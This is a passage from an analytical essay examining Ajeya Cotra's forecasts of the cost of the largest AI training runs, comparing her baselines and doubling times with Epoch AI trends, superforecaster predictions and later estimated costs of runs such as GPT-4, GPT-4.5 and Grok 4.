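A doubling time of six months exactly fits a start at AlphaStar's cost and roughly fits a start at $4 million, but it doesn't fit the two later figures. Doubling every six months from $1 million would bring spending to only $4 million by the end of 2020, a fifth of the $20 million that Cotra thought quite likely. To get from $4 million to $20 million in the second half of 2020, spending would have to double about every two and a half months. It would then double twice in 2021, to $80 million, and after that it could double every ten months and still reach $1 billion on time. If it kept doubling every six months after 2021, it would pass $1 billion in the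 autumn of 2023.

This is consistent, since Cotra expected growth to slow eventually and the slowdown could start before 2025. But it means that two different paths lead to the $1 billion. Spending either jumps in late 2020 and then grows more and more slowly, or starts from AlphaStar and doubles every six months for five years. Someone who doubts that a $20 million run was close in mid-2020 has to rely on the second path, which needs faster growth for longer.

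### Evidence for the six-month doubling

Cotra gave two reasons for thinking this growth was possible: the recent pace of scaling and the resources of companies such as Google.

Hadshar links the pace to OpenAI's 2018 analysis of training compute, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which describes a 300,000-fold increase in the compute of the largest runs between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero. Compute doubled about every three and a half months. The analysis counts operations instead of dollars, but if FLOP per dollar doubles only every two and a half years, cheaper chips explain little of the increase, and spending would have doubled about every four months. At that pace, $1 million in January 2020 would become about $33 billion by January 2025, so Cotra already assumes a considerable slowdown by using a doubling time of six months.

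OpenAI expected cost to end the trend eventually but thought the trend could last several more years if the economic incentive was strong enough. In 2018, most neural-network computing went into running finished models, so a company could move some of those chips to training or justify buying many more. OpenAI believed the hardware for the largest runs had cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, and that the amortised cost was much lower. A $1 billion final run would therefore cost more than a hundred times the purchase price of the hardware for one of those runs.

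Large technology companies could certainly afford this much. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. It is less clear whether they would want to spend it on a training run. Cotra thought there was enough excitement about deep learning for several companies to spend "a few hundred million dollars" on a run with only promising research or very modest commercial value to show for it. That supports the conservative figure of $300 million better than it supports $1 billion. Spending $1 billion would require better commercial results, or at least a stronger expectation of them.

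### Was AlphaStar the most expensive published run?

The spreadsheet that Cotra kept with Tom Davidson uses a rate of 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. At that rate, AlphaStar cost $1.1 million, less than GPT-3 at $2.6 million or AlphaGo Zero at $2.8 million. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* puts all three in the low millions of dollars, at about 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. The passages that Hadshar quotes do not explain why Cotra used AlphaStar as the reference point.

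Even allowing for uncertainty in the FLOP totals, AlphaStar is not the most expensive run. At 33% utilisation, its total rises to 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP and its cost to $1.7 million. OpenAI's lower FLOP count for AlphaGo Zero reduces that run's cost to $1.3 million, which would put it below AlphaStar. But GPT-3, which had been released by the date on Cotra's report, still costs $2.6 million.

The choice makes little difference to the level of spending. GPT-3 and AlphaGo Zero took 2.4 and 2.6 times as much compute as AlphaStar, so both fall within Cotra's range for unreleased runs. If Cotra had applied the same multiple of 2 to 8 to GPT-3, the range would have been $5 million to $21 million, and a $20 million run by the end of 2020 would have needed much less growth, or none. But a multiple that seemed reasonable for a $1 million run from 2019 might not have seemed reasonable for a larger, more recent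 one.

The choice matters more as evidence about growth. At Cotra's conversion rate, AlphaGo Zero, the most expensive published run, cost $2.8 million in October 2017, and the largest new run cost $2.6 million in May 2020. If spending had doubled every six months between those dates, the largest run of May 2020 would have cost about $100 million. Even with OpenAI's lower count for AlphaGo Zero, spending doubled only once in those 31 months. The published runs of these years therefore don't support a six-month doubling time. Any support has to come from the years before AlphaGo Zero or from private runs.

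AlphaGo Zero was arguably an outlier, and so a poor starting point for a trend. Epoch AI later found that costs across all 124 systems in its dataset doubled about every seven months, close to Cotra's assumption. For the 25 large-scale systems since late 2015, the doubling time was about a year and a half, with a 90% range from nine months to three years. The large-scale systems are the closer comparison, because Cotra was forecasting the cost of the largest run, but their trend is also sensitive to the early outliers.

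Cotra also used AlphaStar in estimating how much compute a transformative model would need. Cotra thought that AlphaStar's total, or even a few orders of magnitude more, was unlikely to be enough, because otherwise some company would probably have already trained such a model, or at least one with a massive economic impact. Cotra therefore reduced the probability of low requirements. Using GPT-3 for this comparison would have changed very little, because the factor of 2.4 between the two models is small compared with a range of several orders of magnitude.

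### Final runs and whole projects

Cotra's figures of $1 million and $1 billion cover only the compute for a final training run. In 2020, Cotra estimated that a whole project cost 10 to 100 times as much, which would put AlphaStar's total at $10 million to $100 million. The factor of ten that the spreadsheet's note allows for staff, failed experiments and waste is at the low end of that 10-to-100 range.

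Even a ratio of ten looks high for large language models. Figures that Cottier and colleagues published in 2024 imply that development cost 3.4 to 4.7 times as much as the hardware for the final run. But DeepMind spent years on game-playing systems that needed new methods, and a project of that kind could well have a higher ratio than one that mostly enlarges an existing design.

Cotra expected the ratio to fall to between 2 and 10 in the medium term, counting salaries, data, training environments and smaller experiments. The more a final run costs, the stronger the incentive to spend proportionally less on everything else.

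The $1 billion figure for a 2025 training run depends on a fall in the ratio of the whole project's cost to the training run's cost. If the ratio were between 2 and 10, the project would cost $2 billion to $10 billion, which the largest technology companies could pay from cash. If it stayed at its 2020 level of between 10 and 100, the project would cost $10 billion to $100 billion, and the top of that range is about all the cash that Alphabet or Microsoft had.

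### From $1 billion to $100 billion

For the years after 2025, Cotra stopped extrapolating from past runs and asked how much a company could raise. The argument assumes that a company has already spent about $1 billion on a run and sees a realistic chance of training a transformative model with a larger one. Given that incentive, Cotra reasoned as follows:

- The largest AI companies could quickly spend tens of billions of dollars from cash.
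- Their market value was about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. A company could perhaps borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for such a project, which adds $100 billion to $500 billion.
- If AI kept improving, these companies would grow as a share of the economy over the next 20 years and could raise more.

Cotra concluded that a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project by about 2040. After allowing for the ratio of 2 to 10, Cotra settled on $100 billion for the final run.

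That figure is one choice from a wide range. Dividing a $500 billion project by a ratio of five gives $100 billion, but a $200 billion project with a ratio of ten gives $20 billion, and a $500 billion project with a ratio of two gives $250 billion. The argument also mainly shows what a company could pay. Whether it would borrow half its market value for one risky project depends on how convinced its managers and lenders are, and Cotra assumes from the outset that they are convinced.

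For spending to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years, it has to double 6.6 times, or once every 2.3 years. Cotra rounded this to "about two years", and Epoch AI also gives two. Hadshar gives two years when explaining the reasoning but lists 2.5 among the model's inputs. At a constant rate, spending would reach $181 billion in 2040 if it doubled every two years, and $64 billion if it doubled every 2.5.

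In the model, however, growth slows as spending approaches a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. To reach Cotra's 2040 target of $100 billion, spending therefore has to start with a doubling time shorter than 2.3 years. An initial doubling time of two years fits that target better than 2.5 years does.

In the model, FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, a 64-fold increase over the same 15 years. Together with the hundredfold rise in spending, this raises affordable compute from 4 × 10²⁶ to about 2.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

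### What Cotra changed in 2022

Cotra based the 2020 price of computing on a V100 that rented for about $1 an hour and ran at about a third of its peak speed. With the faster version of the chip, this gives:

125 trillion FLOP per second × ⅓ × 3,600 ÷ $1 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar

The slower version gives 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Both results are slightly above the 1.2 × 10¹⁷ in the spreadsheet, but the inputs are approximate. If FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years from 1.2 × 10¹⁷ in 2020, it reaches 4.8 × 10¹⁷ in 2025, close to the 4 × 10¹⁷ in the original model.

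In August 2022, Cotra published an update that found this price too high for three reasons, which Hadshar quotes:

- Nvidia's A100, which came out in late 2020, gave two to three times as much computing per dollar as the V100. Cotra now thought the V100 a better guide to 2018 or 2019 than to 2020.
- Large companies paid two to three times less than the rental price.
- Utilisation had improved from about a third to perhaps 50%, which gives another factor of 1.5.

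Multiplied together, these changes make computing 6 to 13.5 times cheaper. Cotra's new figure for 2025 was 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, 9.5 times the old one. Multiplying the middle of each range gives almost exactly the same increase (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 ≈ 9.4).

Cotra changed the spending forecast only slightly. A $1 billion training run by 2025 now seemed "a little less likely" because a market downturn had hit technology companies especially hard. Hadshar's later comparison still uses $1 billion as Cotra's forecast.

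The new price affected how much compute a given budget could buy, and this effect was much larger than that of any likely cut in spending. At 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, $1 billion buys 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Even the conservative $300 million would buy 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, almost three times what $1 billion bought in the original model.

Only the discount for large companies clearly applies to the runs of 2019 and 2020, because the A100 came too late for them and OpenAI's utilisation with GPT-3 was well below a third. The discount lowers the range for unreleased runs to between $0.7 million and $4 million. This makes the $1 billion harder to reach by extrapolation, even though the discount increases what the money would buy. Spending would have to double every 5.3 months to grow from AlphaStar's discounted cost of about $0.4 million in January 2020 to $1 billion five years later.

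## How the choice of baseline changes projected spending

Suppose two forecasters agree that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, but one starts from $1 million and the other from $35 million. They would expect spending to reach $1 billion about ten years apart. If they used a doubling time of six months, their dates would differ by only about two and a half years.

### Turning a ratio into years

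If spending starts at S and doubles every D years, then after t years it has reached:

spending = S × 2^(t ÷ D)

Now suppose the true baseline is k times the one the forecaster used. Growth takes log₂(k) doublings to cover that ratio (log₂(35) is 5.1, because 1 has to double 5.1 times to reach 35), and each doubling takes D years. Spending therefore reaches any given level earlier than forecast by:

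shift in years = log₂(k) × D

The table applies this rule to some ratios between published figures. A doubling time of 1.5 years is roughly what Epoch AI found for large-scale systems.

| Baselines compared | Ratio | Shift if spending doubles every 6 months | Every 1.5 years | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 at $1.1 million or $4.6 million | 4.2 | 1.0 years | 3.1 years | 4.1 years |
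| 2025 spending of $60 million or $1 billion | 17 | 2.0 years | 6.1 years | 8.1 years |
| AlphaGo Zero at $1.5 million or $35.4 million | 24 | 2.3 years | 6.8 years | 9.1 years |
| AlphaStar at $1 million or AlphaGo Zero at $35 million | 35 | 2.6 years | 7.7 years | 10.3 years |

These shifts apply to the dates when spending reaches a given level. Cotra's report forecasts when somebody can afford to train a transformative model, and that date moves less. *Transformative AI and Compute* explains that Cotra's model multiplies spending by FLOP per dollar and by a factor for better algorithms. If spending doubles every two years, FLOP per dollar doubles every two and a half, and better algorithms halve the compute required every three, the product doubles about every ten months. A 35-fold error in spending then moves the date by about four years instead of ten. The delay is longer if the compute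 requirement is high, because in the model all three kinds of growth eventually level off.

A ceiling on spending limits how long an error in the baseline affects the forecast. Suppose the ceiling is 1% of US GDP, which was $233 billion in 2021, and spending doubles every two years until it gets there. Spending of $1 billion at the start of 2025 would reach the ceiling in 2040, and spending of $60 million would reach it in 2048, after which the two forecasts are the same.

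### When an error in the baseline drops out

If a forecaster bases the $1 billion for 2025 only on companies' cash and expected earnings from AI, the cost of AlphaStar has no effect on any later year. Raising the January 2020 baseline from $1 million to $35 million would only slow the doubling needed to reach $1 billion, from every six months to about once a year. A forecaster who instead kept the six-month doubling time would get $36 billion for 2025. Cotra used both kinds of argument, so the 2020 baseline had some influence on the $1 billion, but the published reasoning doesn't show how much.

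An error in the price of computing can also cancel out. Cotra inferred that AlphaStar cost $1.08 million by dividing 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP by 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Leaving aside improvements in hardware, if spending grows a thousandfold and the model converts it back to FLOP at the same rate, the result is 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, whatever the rate. If a dollar bought half as much computing, AlphaStar would have cost $2.17 million and the later run would cost $2.17 billion, but that run would still use 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

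The same error returns if a forecaster calculates a run's cost at one price and converts it to compute at another. The Register's list-price figure for AlphaStar was $3.24 million. At Cotra's rate, that would buy 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, three times the figure Cotra used for the run's compute. Huang's $35.4 million for AlphaGo Zero would buy 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 12 times what the run took. A forecaster who combined Huang's cost with Cotra's rate would expect every level of compute 1.8 years too early if spending doubled every six months, and about seven years too early if it doubled every two years.

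In 2022, Cotra corrected for the discounts that large companies get, which increased FLOP per dollar but also cut AlphaStar's estimated cost by a factor of two to three. If the $1 billion figure was extrapolated from AlphaStar, it should have fallen by the same factor, leaving the amount of compute it could buy unchanged. If it was a judgement about what companies would pay, it should have stayed the same and bought more compute. Cotra left it almost unchanged, which makes sense only if it was mainly a judgement about budgets.

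Using the same price on both sides also matters when comparing forecasts. In a 2023 study, Epoch AI estimated that Minerva, Google's mathematical language model, cost $3.27 million in June 2022, the most of any system in the study. If that cost grew by half an order of magnitude a year, the largest run would cost about $60 million at the start of 2025, about a seventeenth of Cotra's $1 billion forecast.

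The two forecasts use different prices for compute. Epoch AI's figure is based on the average purchase price of a GPU, at which a dollar bought about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in May 2020. If that amount doubles every 2.45 years, as in the study, a dollar buys about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at the start of 2025. Cotra's original model uses 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Epoch AI's $60 million therefore buys about 10²⁶ FLOP, and Cotra's $1 billion buys four times as much. At a two-year doubling time, the forecasts are four years apart in compute, compared with eight years in dollars. With Cotra's 2022 price, however, the $1 billion buys almost 40 times as much compute as Epoch AI's $60 million.

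Errors in the price of computing don't cancel when a limit is set in dollars. If the price is wrong by a factor of two, so is the amount of compute that a company's cash or 1% of GDP can buy. Errors in the FLOP total don't cancel either.

### How the baseline affects the growth rate

The shift rule assumes that the growth rate stays the same when the baseline changes, but forecasters often estimate growth from the same runs that provide the baseline. If they know what a later run cost but overestimate the cost of an earlier one, they will underestimate growth, and every projection beyond the later date will be too low. With a fixed growth rate, the same mistake would make every projection too high.

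AlphaGo Zero and Minerva show how large this effect can be. If AlphaGo Zero cost $1.5 million in October 2017 and Minerva cost $3.27 million in June 2022, spending doubled every 4.2 years. OpenAI's lower FLOP count reduces the AlphaGo Zero estimate to $0.7 million and the doubling time to 2.1 years. If these trends continued, spending would reach 1% of US GDP around 2090 with the higher estimate and around 2057 with the lower one, so a twofold disagreement about a single run moves the date by 33 years. Comparing Huang's $35.4 million estimate for AlphaGo Zero with Epoch AI's figure for Minerva would even suggest that spending had fallen by a factor of ten.

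Two data points are too few for a forecast, and Epoch AI fitted its trends to many more. For all systems, it found a doubling time of seven months, or growth of 0.49 orders of magnitude a year (with a 90% range of 0.37 to 0.56). For large-scale systems, it found a doubling time of a year and a half, or 0.2 orders of magnitude a year.

Random errors in the FLOP totals had little effect on these rates when Epoch AI repeated its calculation 1,000 times, multiplying each system's total by a different random factor between 0.5 and 2. The choice of period mattered more. For systems published from September 2015 to 2022, the growth rate was 0.44 orders of magnitude a year. Starting the period on 20 October 2017, just after AlphaGo Zero, raised the rate to 0.58 and shortened the doubling time from 8.2 months to 6.2. AlphaGo may not explain the whole difference, because the later start removed 18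 systems, including others besides the versions of AlphaGo, and the 90% ranges for the two rates overlap heavily.

Epoch AI used these growth rates to project when the largest run would cost 1% of 2021 US GDP. It also made two projections that relied more on judgement. One adjusted for likely biases in the cost estimates and for an expected slowdown in growth. The other, its overall best guess, gave more weight to other people's views, including Cotra's.

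| Starting point | Growth in orders of magnitude a year | Year that spending reaches $233 billion | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva, $3.27 million in June 2022 | 0.49 | 2032 | 2031–2036 |
| Minerva, $3.27 million in June 2022 | 0.2 | 2047 | 2035–2071 |
| $200 million in 2025 | 0.3 | 2036 | 2032–2065 |
| $380 million in 2025 | 0.2 | 2040 | 2033–2062 |

The projections from Minerva share a baseline, so the 15-year gap between them comes entirely from the growth rate. The two rows with a growth rate of 0.2 show the effect of the baseline. At that rate, Minerva's cost would grow to only about $10 million by 2025. Starting from $380 million instead makes the projected date seven years earlier.

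Neither of the fitted rates can hold for long. If both continued, an average system would cost about $500 million at the start of 2030 and a large-scale one only $80 million. Epoch AI recognised that the slower trend for large-scale systems could not last, and attributed it mainly to early outliers such as AlphaGo Zero. It still thought this trend the better guide to long-run limits on spending. That judgement is reasonable, but a rate that depends so much on a few runs from 2016 and 2017 is weak evidence about spending over the following few years.

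### Two projections from a much faster trend

Two other projections used the fast compute trend that OpenAI published in 2018. Both aimed to show that this growth could not continue.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for AI Impacts, started from AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million. Carey reached this figure in two ways:

- Starting from the $35 million that Hassabis reportedly gave for the hardware, Carey allowed for its other uses and for running costs such as electricity, and put the computing for AlphaGo Zero at $10 million to $30 million.
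- Starting from the $35 million rental price of the final run, Carey guessed that Google's own costs were about a tenth of that, or roughly $3 million, and that experiments brought the total to between $3 million and $10 million.

The $10 million therefore includes experiments before the final run, unlike Cotra's $1 million for AlphaStar. For the final run alone, Carey's $3 million is close to Cotra and Davidson's $2.8 million. Much of the apparent tenfold difference between the baselines thus comes from counting different costs.

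Carey then subtracted the effect of cheaper hardware from the growth in compute and found that costs rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that pace, a run would cost $200 billion, about 1% of US GDP, within five to six years. Carey made a small mistake in the calculation by treating a tenfold increase in compute every 0.97 years as 0.97 tenfold increases per year. With the correct conversion, costs rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.3 years and reach $200 billion after 4.5 to 5.5 years.

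Because costs grow so fast in this forecast, the starting cost hardly affects the date of the $200 billion run. Starting from $1.5 million would delay it by about a year, and starting from $35 million would bring it forward by seven or eight months. The starting date matters almost as much as the starting cost. Carey counted from July 2018, nine months after DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, and at this pace costs double about twice in nine months.

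Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, did not start from a particular run at all. They extended OpenAI's trend line, with compute doubling every 3.4 months, and priced the result in TPU time. A third-generation board at its advertised peak speed takes about 57 hours to perform one petaflop/s-day, which costs about $450. On this basis, the trend line gives the following costs:

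| Date | Compute on the trend line | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's release in 2020 | 20,000 petaflop/s-days | $9.4 million |
| End of 2021 | just over 1 million petaflop/s-days | over $450 million |
| October 2024 | not stated | more than the Apollo programme's peak share of GDP, about $450 billion |
| June 2026 | not stated | more than US GDP |

GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days of compute, or $1.65 million at the same price, so it was well below the trend. Lohn and Musser assumed that chips run at full speed, which makes all their cost estimates too low, and acknowledged that $4.6 million was probably closer for GPT-3. Applying the same growth to GPT-3's actual compute gives about $80 million for the end of 2021 at their price, or $220 million starting from $4.6 million.

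Epoch AI objected that almost certainly no known model cost $450 million to train in 2021, and was 70% confident that the most expensive run that year cost less than $45 million. Lohn and Musser told Epoch AI that they had meant the figure mainly to show that the growth was unsustainable, a conclusion that doesn't depend much on the starting cost.

The choice of baseline affects the forecast less than the growth rate does. Epoch AI's estimate for Megatron-Turing NLG, from late 2021, is $3 million when based on the price of the GPU actually used. That is 1/150 of $450 million, but with a doubling time of 3.4 months, starting from the lower figure delays the date when a run costs as much as US GDP by only two years, to 2028. If FLOP per dollar also doubled every two years, the date based on $450 million would move only from June 2026 to May 2027. If spending instead grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude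 a year, the cost of a run would not rise from $3 million in late 2021 to the size of 2021 US GDP until about 2036.

By then there was evidence that the fast trend had ended. According to the forum post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, the compute used in the largest run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling around ten times in the previous three years. The post estimated that a run on the trend would by 2021 have needed about 100 times GPT-3's compute and cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

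### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Some people drew the opposite conclusion from the same slowdown and expected spending to stay nearly flat. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, who had unusually good records in earlier forecasting competitions. Three questions covered inputs to Cotra's model, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each one. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, far below Cotra's $1 billion for 2025.

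Many participants started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier, according to Hadshar. One team noted that a run on the old trend would have cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion in 2021, while GPT-3 had cost "only $4.6mn". Another thought that costs had stayed at about $10 million for several years, because AlphaZero and PaLM were in the same range. Using an expensive early run like AlphaZero as the baseline can hide later growth.

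The forecast for 2024 was plausible given the published data. Spending would have to double about every 18 months to grow from $4.6 million in mid-2020 to $35 million at the end of 2024, the same rate that Epoch AI found for large-scale systems. But the $4.6 million was already a poor estimate of what the largest run cost. The tournament question included unreleased models, and Hadshar found no sign that the participants had considered this. Multiplying their forecast by Cotra's factor of two to eight for such models gives a range of $70 million to $280 million. The upper end is close to Cotra's conservative forecast of $300 million.

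The larger disagreement was about later growth. Hadshar inferred a doubling time of 8.4 years from the superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2050, which implies that the largest run in 2050 would cost only about $300 million. When growth is this slow, the baseline matters a lot under the shift rule. Spending would take almost 41 years to grow from $35 million to $1 billion, compared with 12 years at the 2.5-year doubling time that Hadshar lists for Cotra.

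Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model without changing the amount of compute a transformative model would need. The probability that somebody could afford this compute by 2050 fell from about 46% to about 20%, and the median date moved from about 2050 to about 2090. The median was about 2065 with the superforecasters' most aggressive inputs and later than 2100 with their most conservative ones.

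Hadshar attributes most of this change to the doubling times for spending and for FLOP per dollar, with spending growth as the largest single factor. The table shows each factor's effect on affordable compute separately, using the inputs from Cotra's original model. It assumes steady growth up to a spending ceiling of 1% of US GDP, which would be about $550 billion in 2050. Each ratio is the compute affordable under Cotra's input divided by the compute affordable under the superforecasters' input.

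| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Ratio by 2040 | Ratio by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending at the start of 2025 | $1 billion | $35 million | 29 | 29 |
| Doubling time of spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 19 | 70 |
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Doubling time of FLOP per dollar | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 5 | 15 |
| All four together | | | about 1,500 | about 17,000 |

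Up to 2040, the baseline makes more difference than either doubling time. By 2050, slower growth in spending makes the most difference, and the two doubling times together account for a factor of about 1,000, compared with 29 for the baseline. The 2050 result agrees with Hadshar's ranking, since the median dates are 2050 and later.

The superforecasters' expectation of faster algorithmic progress partly offsets these differences. They expected algorithms to halve the compute needed for a task every 1.6 years, while Cotra expected a halving every 2 to 3.5 years. However, the tournament asked about one standard image-recognition test, where progress is probably easier than on the broad abilities of a transformative model.

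The forecasters' hardware predictions also have a baseline problem. On one team, five of the eight forecasters relied on outdated GPU prices, and many participants predicted future prices higher than those already available. The forecasters were also predicting a chip's retail price, while Cotra's 2022 figure includes the discounts large companies get.

Hadshar cautions that the 2090 median is not the superforecasters' own view, since they probably would not have accepted the rest of Cotra's model. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, far lower than the roughly 35% from the model with their inputs.

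Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who reviewed the comparison, replied that it left out the most important input, the amount of compute needed to train a transformative model. He said that the median moved to about 2030 when he replaced Cotra's distribution for this requirement with one he found reasonable and kept her other inputs. A more extreme distribution than Cotra's could push the date arbitrarily far into the future. Hadshar agreed that the requirement was more subjective and mattered more than the other inputs, but said that those inputs still had a large effect for anyone who accepted Cotra's distribution.

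The numbers support Kokotajlo's point. Among Cotra's hypotheses based on a model with roughly the computing power of a human brain, the median requirements span seven orders of magnitude, while a 35-fold difference in the baseline spans only about 1.5.

The superforecasters' inputs delay the date when somebody can afford a transformative model, and the delay is longer if the model needs more compute. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed every three years in Cotra's case and every 1.6 years in the superforecasters', until they have cut it by a factor of 1,000. If the model needs 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, somebody can afford it in about 2032 with Cotra's original inputs and 2037 with the superforecasters'. If it needs 10³³ FLOP, the dates are about 2044 and 2067, because in the superforecasters' case the gains from algorithms run out around 2041 and spending then doubles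 only every 8.4 years.

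## The projections against what was later spent

Cotra forecast that the largest training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion. The most expensive one with a published estimate, xAI's Grok 4, cost about $490 million. The gap was wider in earlier years, when the most expensive run with a published estimate cost a tenth of Cotra's figure for 2020 and less than a twentieth of the figure for 2021. These comparisons use the amortised cost of hardware and energy for the final run wherever an estimate exists.

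### The forecasts for 2020 and 2021

Cotra thought it quite likely that somebody would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. GPT-3 cost about $2 million in 2020, and Megatron-Turing NLG about $3 million in late 2021. PaLM was published in April 2022, after both dates, and estimates of its cost range from $3.2 million to $23 million depending on the method, still well below $80 million.

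Cotra's forecasts included unreleased runs, so published runs alone can't show whether the forecasts were accurate. A $20 million run was physically possible in 2020. At GPT-3's cost per GPU-hour, it would have used 10,000 V100s for about five months. But its developer would have had to build a model ten times as expensive as GPT-3 and keep it secret for years. For late 2021, applying Cotra's own multiple of two to eight for unreleased runs to Megatron-Turing NLG gives only $6 million to $24 million.

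Cottier and colleagues estimate GPT-4's amortised training cost at $40 million and note that OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. The most expensive published run at that time was Minerva, which Epoch AI estimated to have cost $3.27 million. For those seven months, the most expensive completed run therefore cost about twelve times as much as the most expensive published one, a bigger gap than Cotra had assumed.

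Even so, GPT-4 cost $40 million, half the forecast $80 million, and finished training eight months after the 2021 deadline. For that forecast to have come true, another developer must have spent more than OpenAI did on GPT-4, before GPT-4 had finished training, and left no evidence of it. Both forecasts were very probably wrong.

The second miss looks smaller when training is costed at cloud prices. A list of inflation-adjusted training costs in Nana Bianca's *Charted* gives $79 million for GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The list doesn't include a method, but both figures fit the ratios between Stanford's cloud prices and the amortised estimates. On that measure, spending reached $80 million about eight months later than projected.

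### The trend since 2016

Cottier and colleagues fitted their trend to 41 models published between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. GPT-4 was the most expensive at $40 million, followed by Gemini Ultra at $30 million. Costs grew by 2.4 times a year, with a 90% range from 2.0 to 2.9, which means they doubled about every nine months. Continuing from GPT-4's publication in March 2023 gives:

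$40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion at the start of 2027

The study therefore projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by then, two years after the start of Cotra's target year.

The paper does not discuss AlphaGo Zero, but it seems to have kept the AlphaGo systems in the trend, since Our World in Data lists AlphaGo Lee, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero in its republished version of the study's cost data. These systems distort this trend much less than they distorted Epoch AI's 2023 trend for large-scale systems, in which costs grew by only 1.6 times a year. Projecting back from GPT-4 at 2.4 times a year gives a cost of about $350,000 in October 2017. Epoch AI's current table puts AlphaGo Zero at $600,000, less than twice as much.

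When the researchers left out models trained on TPUs, the growth rate rose to about threefold a year. This removed AlphaGo Zero from the beginning of the period and PaLM and Gemini Ultra from the end. The estimated cost of a TPU may be too low for all of these models, so the faster growth could come from the removals at either end.

More recent growth looks faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training costs are rising by 3.5 times a year, a doubling time of six and a half months, compared with the six months Cotra had assumed.

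### The largest runs of 2024 and 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI estimated that training it took 246 million hours on H100s, the Nvidia chips that succeeded the A100, and priced those hours in two ways. Renting the chips at $1.90 to $2.20 an hour gives $490 million. Charging the run for the value the chips lost, plus 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, also gives $490 million.

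The agreement between the two methods makes the price more credible but not the hours, because both methods use the same figure for hours. Epoch AI based that figure on what was known about Grok 3 and on assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up from it, and it describes xAI's public statements as often vague.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is the other candidate. Epoch AI gives a range for each input to its cost:

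| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| H100s in the cluster | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Length of the run | 90 days | 165 days |
| Rent per H100-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |

Using the geometric midpoint of each range gives 185 million GPU-hours and a cost of about $390 million for GPT-4.5. Using all the low values gives $130 million, and using all the high values gives $1.2 billion, so the cost would have passed $1 billion only if nearly every value was at the top of its range. The run probably lasted from May to September 2024.

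Cottier and colleagues cite an April 2024 claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that companies would spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run that year. But Anthropic's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, cost much less. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars to train" and that future models would be much bigger, according to a note by Mollick reproduced on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025). Amodei was speaking about the whole industry, so the two statements can both be true, but no 2024 run is known to have cost close to a billion dollars.

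Spending on final training runs did not rise with every new model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's. It could have scaled up the later stages of GPT-5's training, but that would have taken more time, and the company was under pressure from competitors.

The table compares these runs with the simplest version of Cotra's projected spending path, which starts at $1 million in January 2020 and doubles every six months. GPT-4.5's cost is based on rental prices, which for H100s are about the same as amortised cost. The figure for Megatron-Turing NLG comes from Epoch AI's older method, which leaves out the cost of the servers.

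| Run | Date | Estimated cost | Doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | published May 2020 | $2 million | $1.6 million |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | published October 2021 | $3 million | $11 million |
| GPT-4 | trained by August 2022 | $40 million | $36 million |
| GPT-4.5 | trained by September 2024 | $390 million | $650 million |
| Grok 4 | published July 2025 | $490 million | $2.0 billion |

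The steady path was a much more accurate projection than the $20 million and $80 million figures Cotra gave alongside it. Spending barely changed in 2020 and 2021, then rose thirteenfold in ten months to almost exactly the level the path projected. It fell behind the path again after GPT-4. Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, spending doubled about every eight months on average.

Other forecasters did worse. The superforecasters' median forecast of $35 million for the end of 2024 was already too low by August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and their tournament was still running. Lohn and Musser's trend line reached $450 million for 2021, but no training run cost that much until Grok 4's. Epoch AI's best guess from January 2023, $380 million for 2025, came closest, although its author had two and a half more years of evidence than Cotra and gave a 90% range of $55 million to $1.5 billion.

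### Spending in 2026

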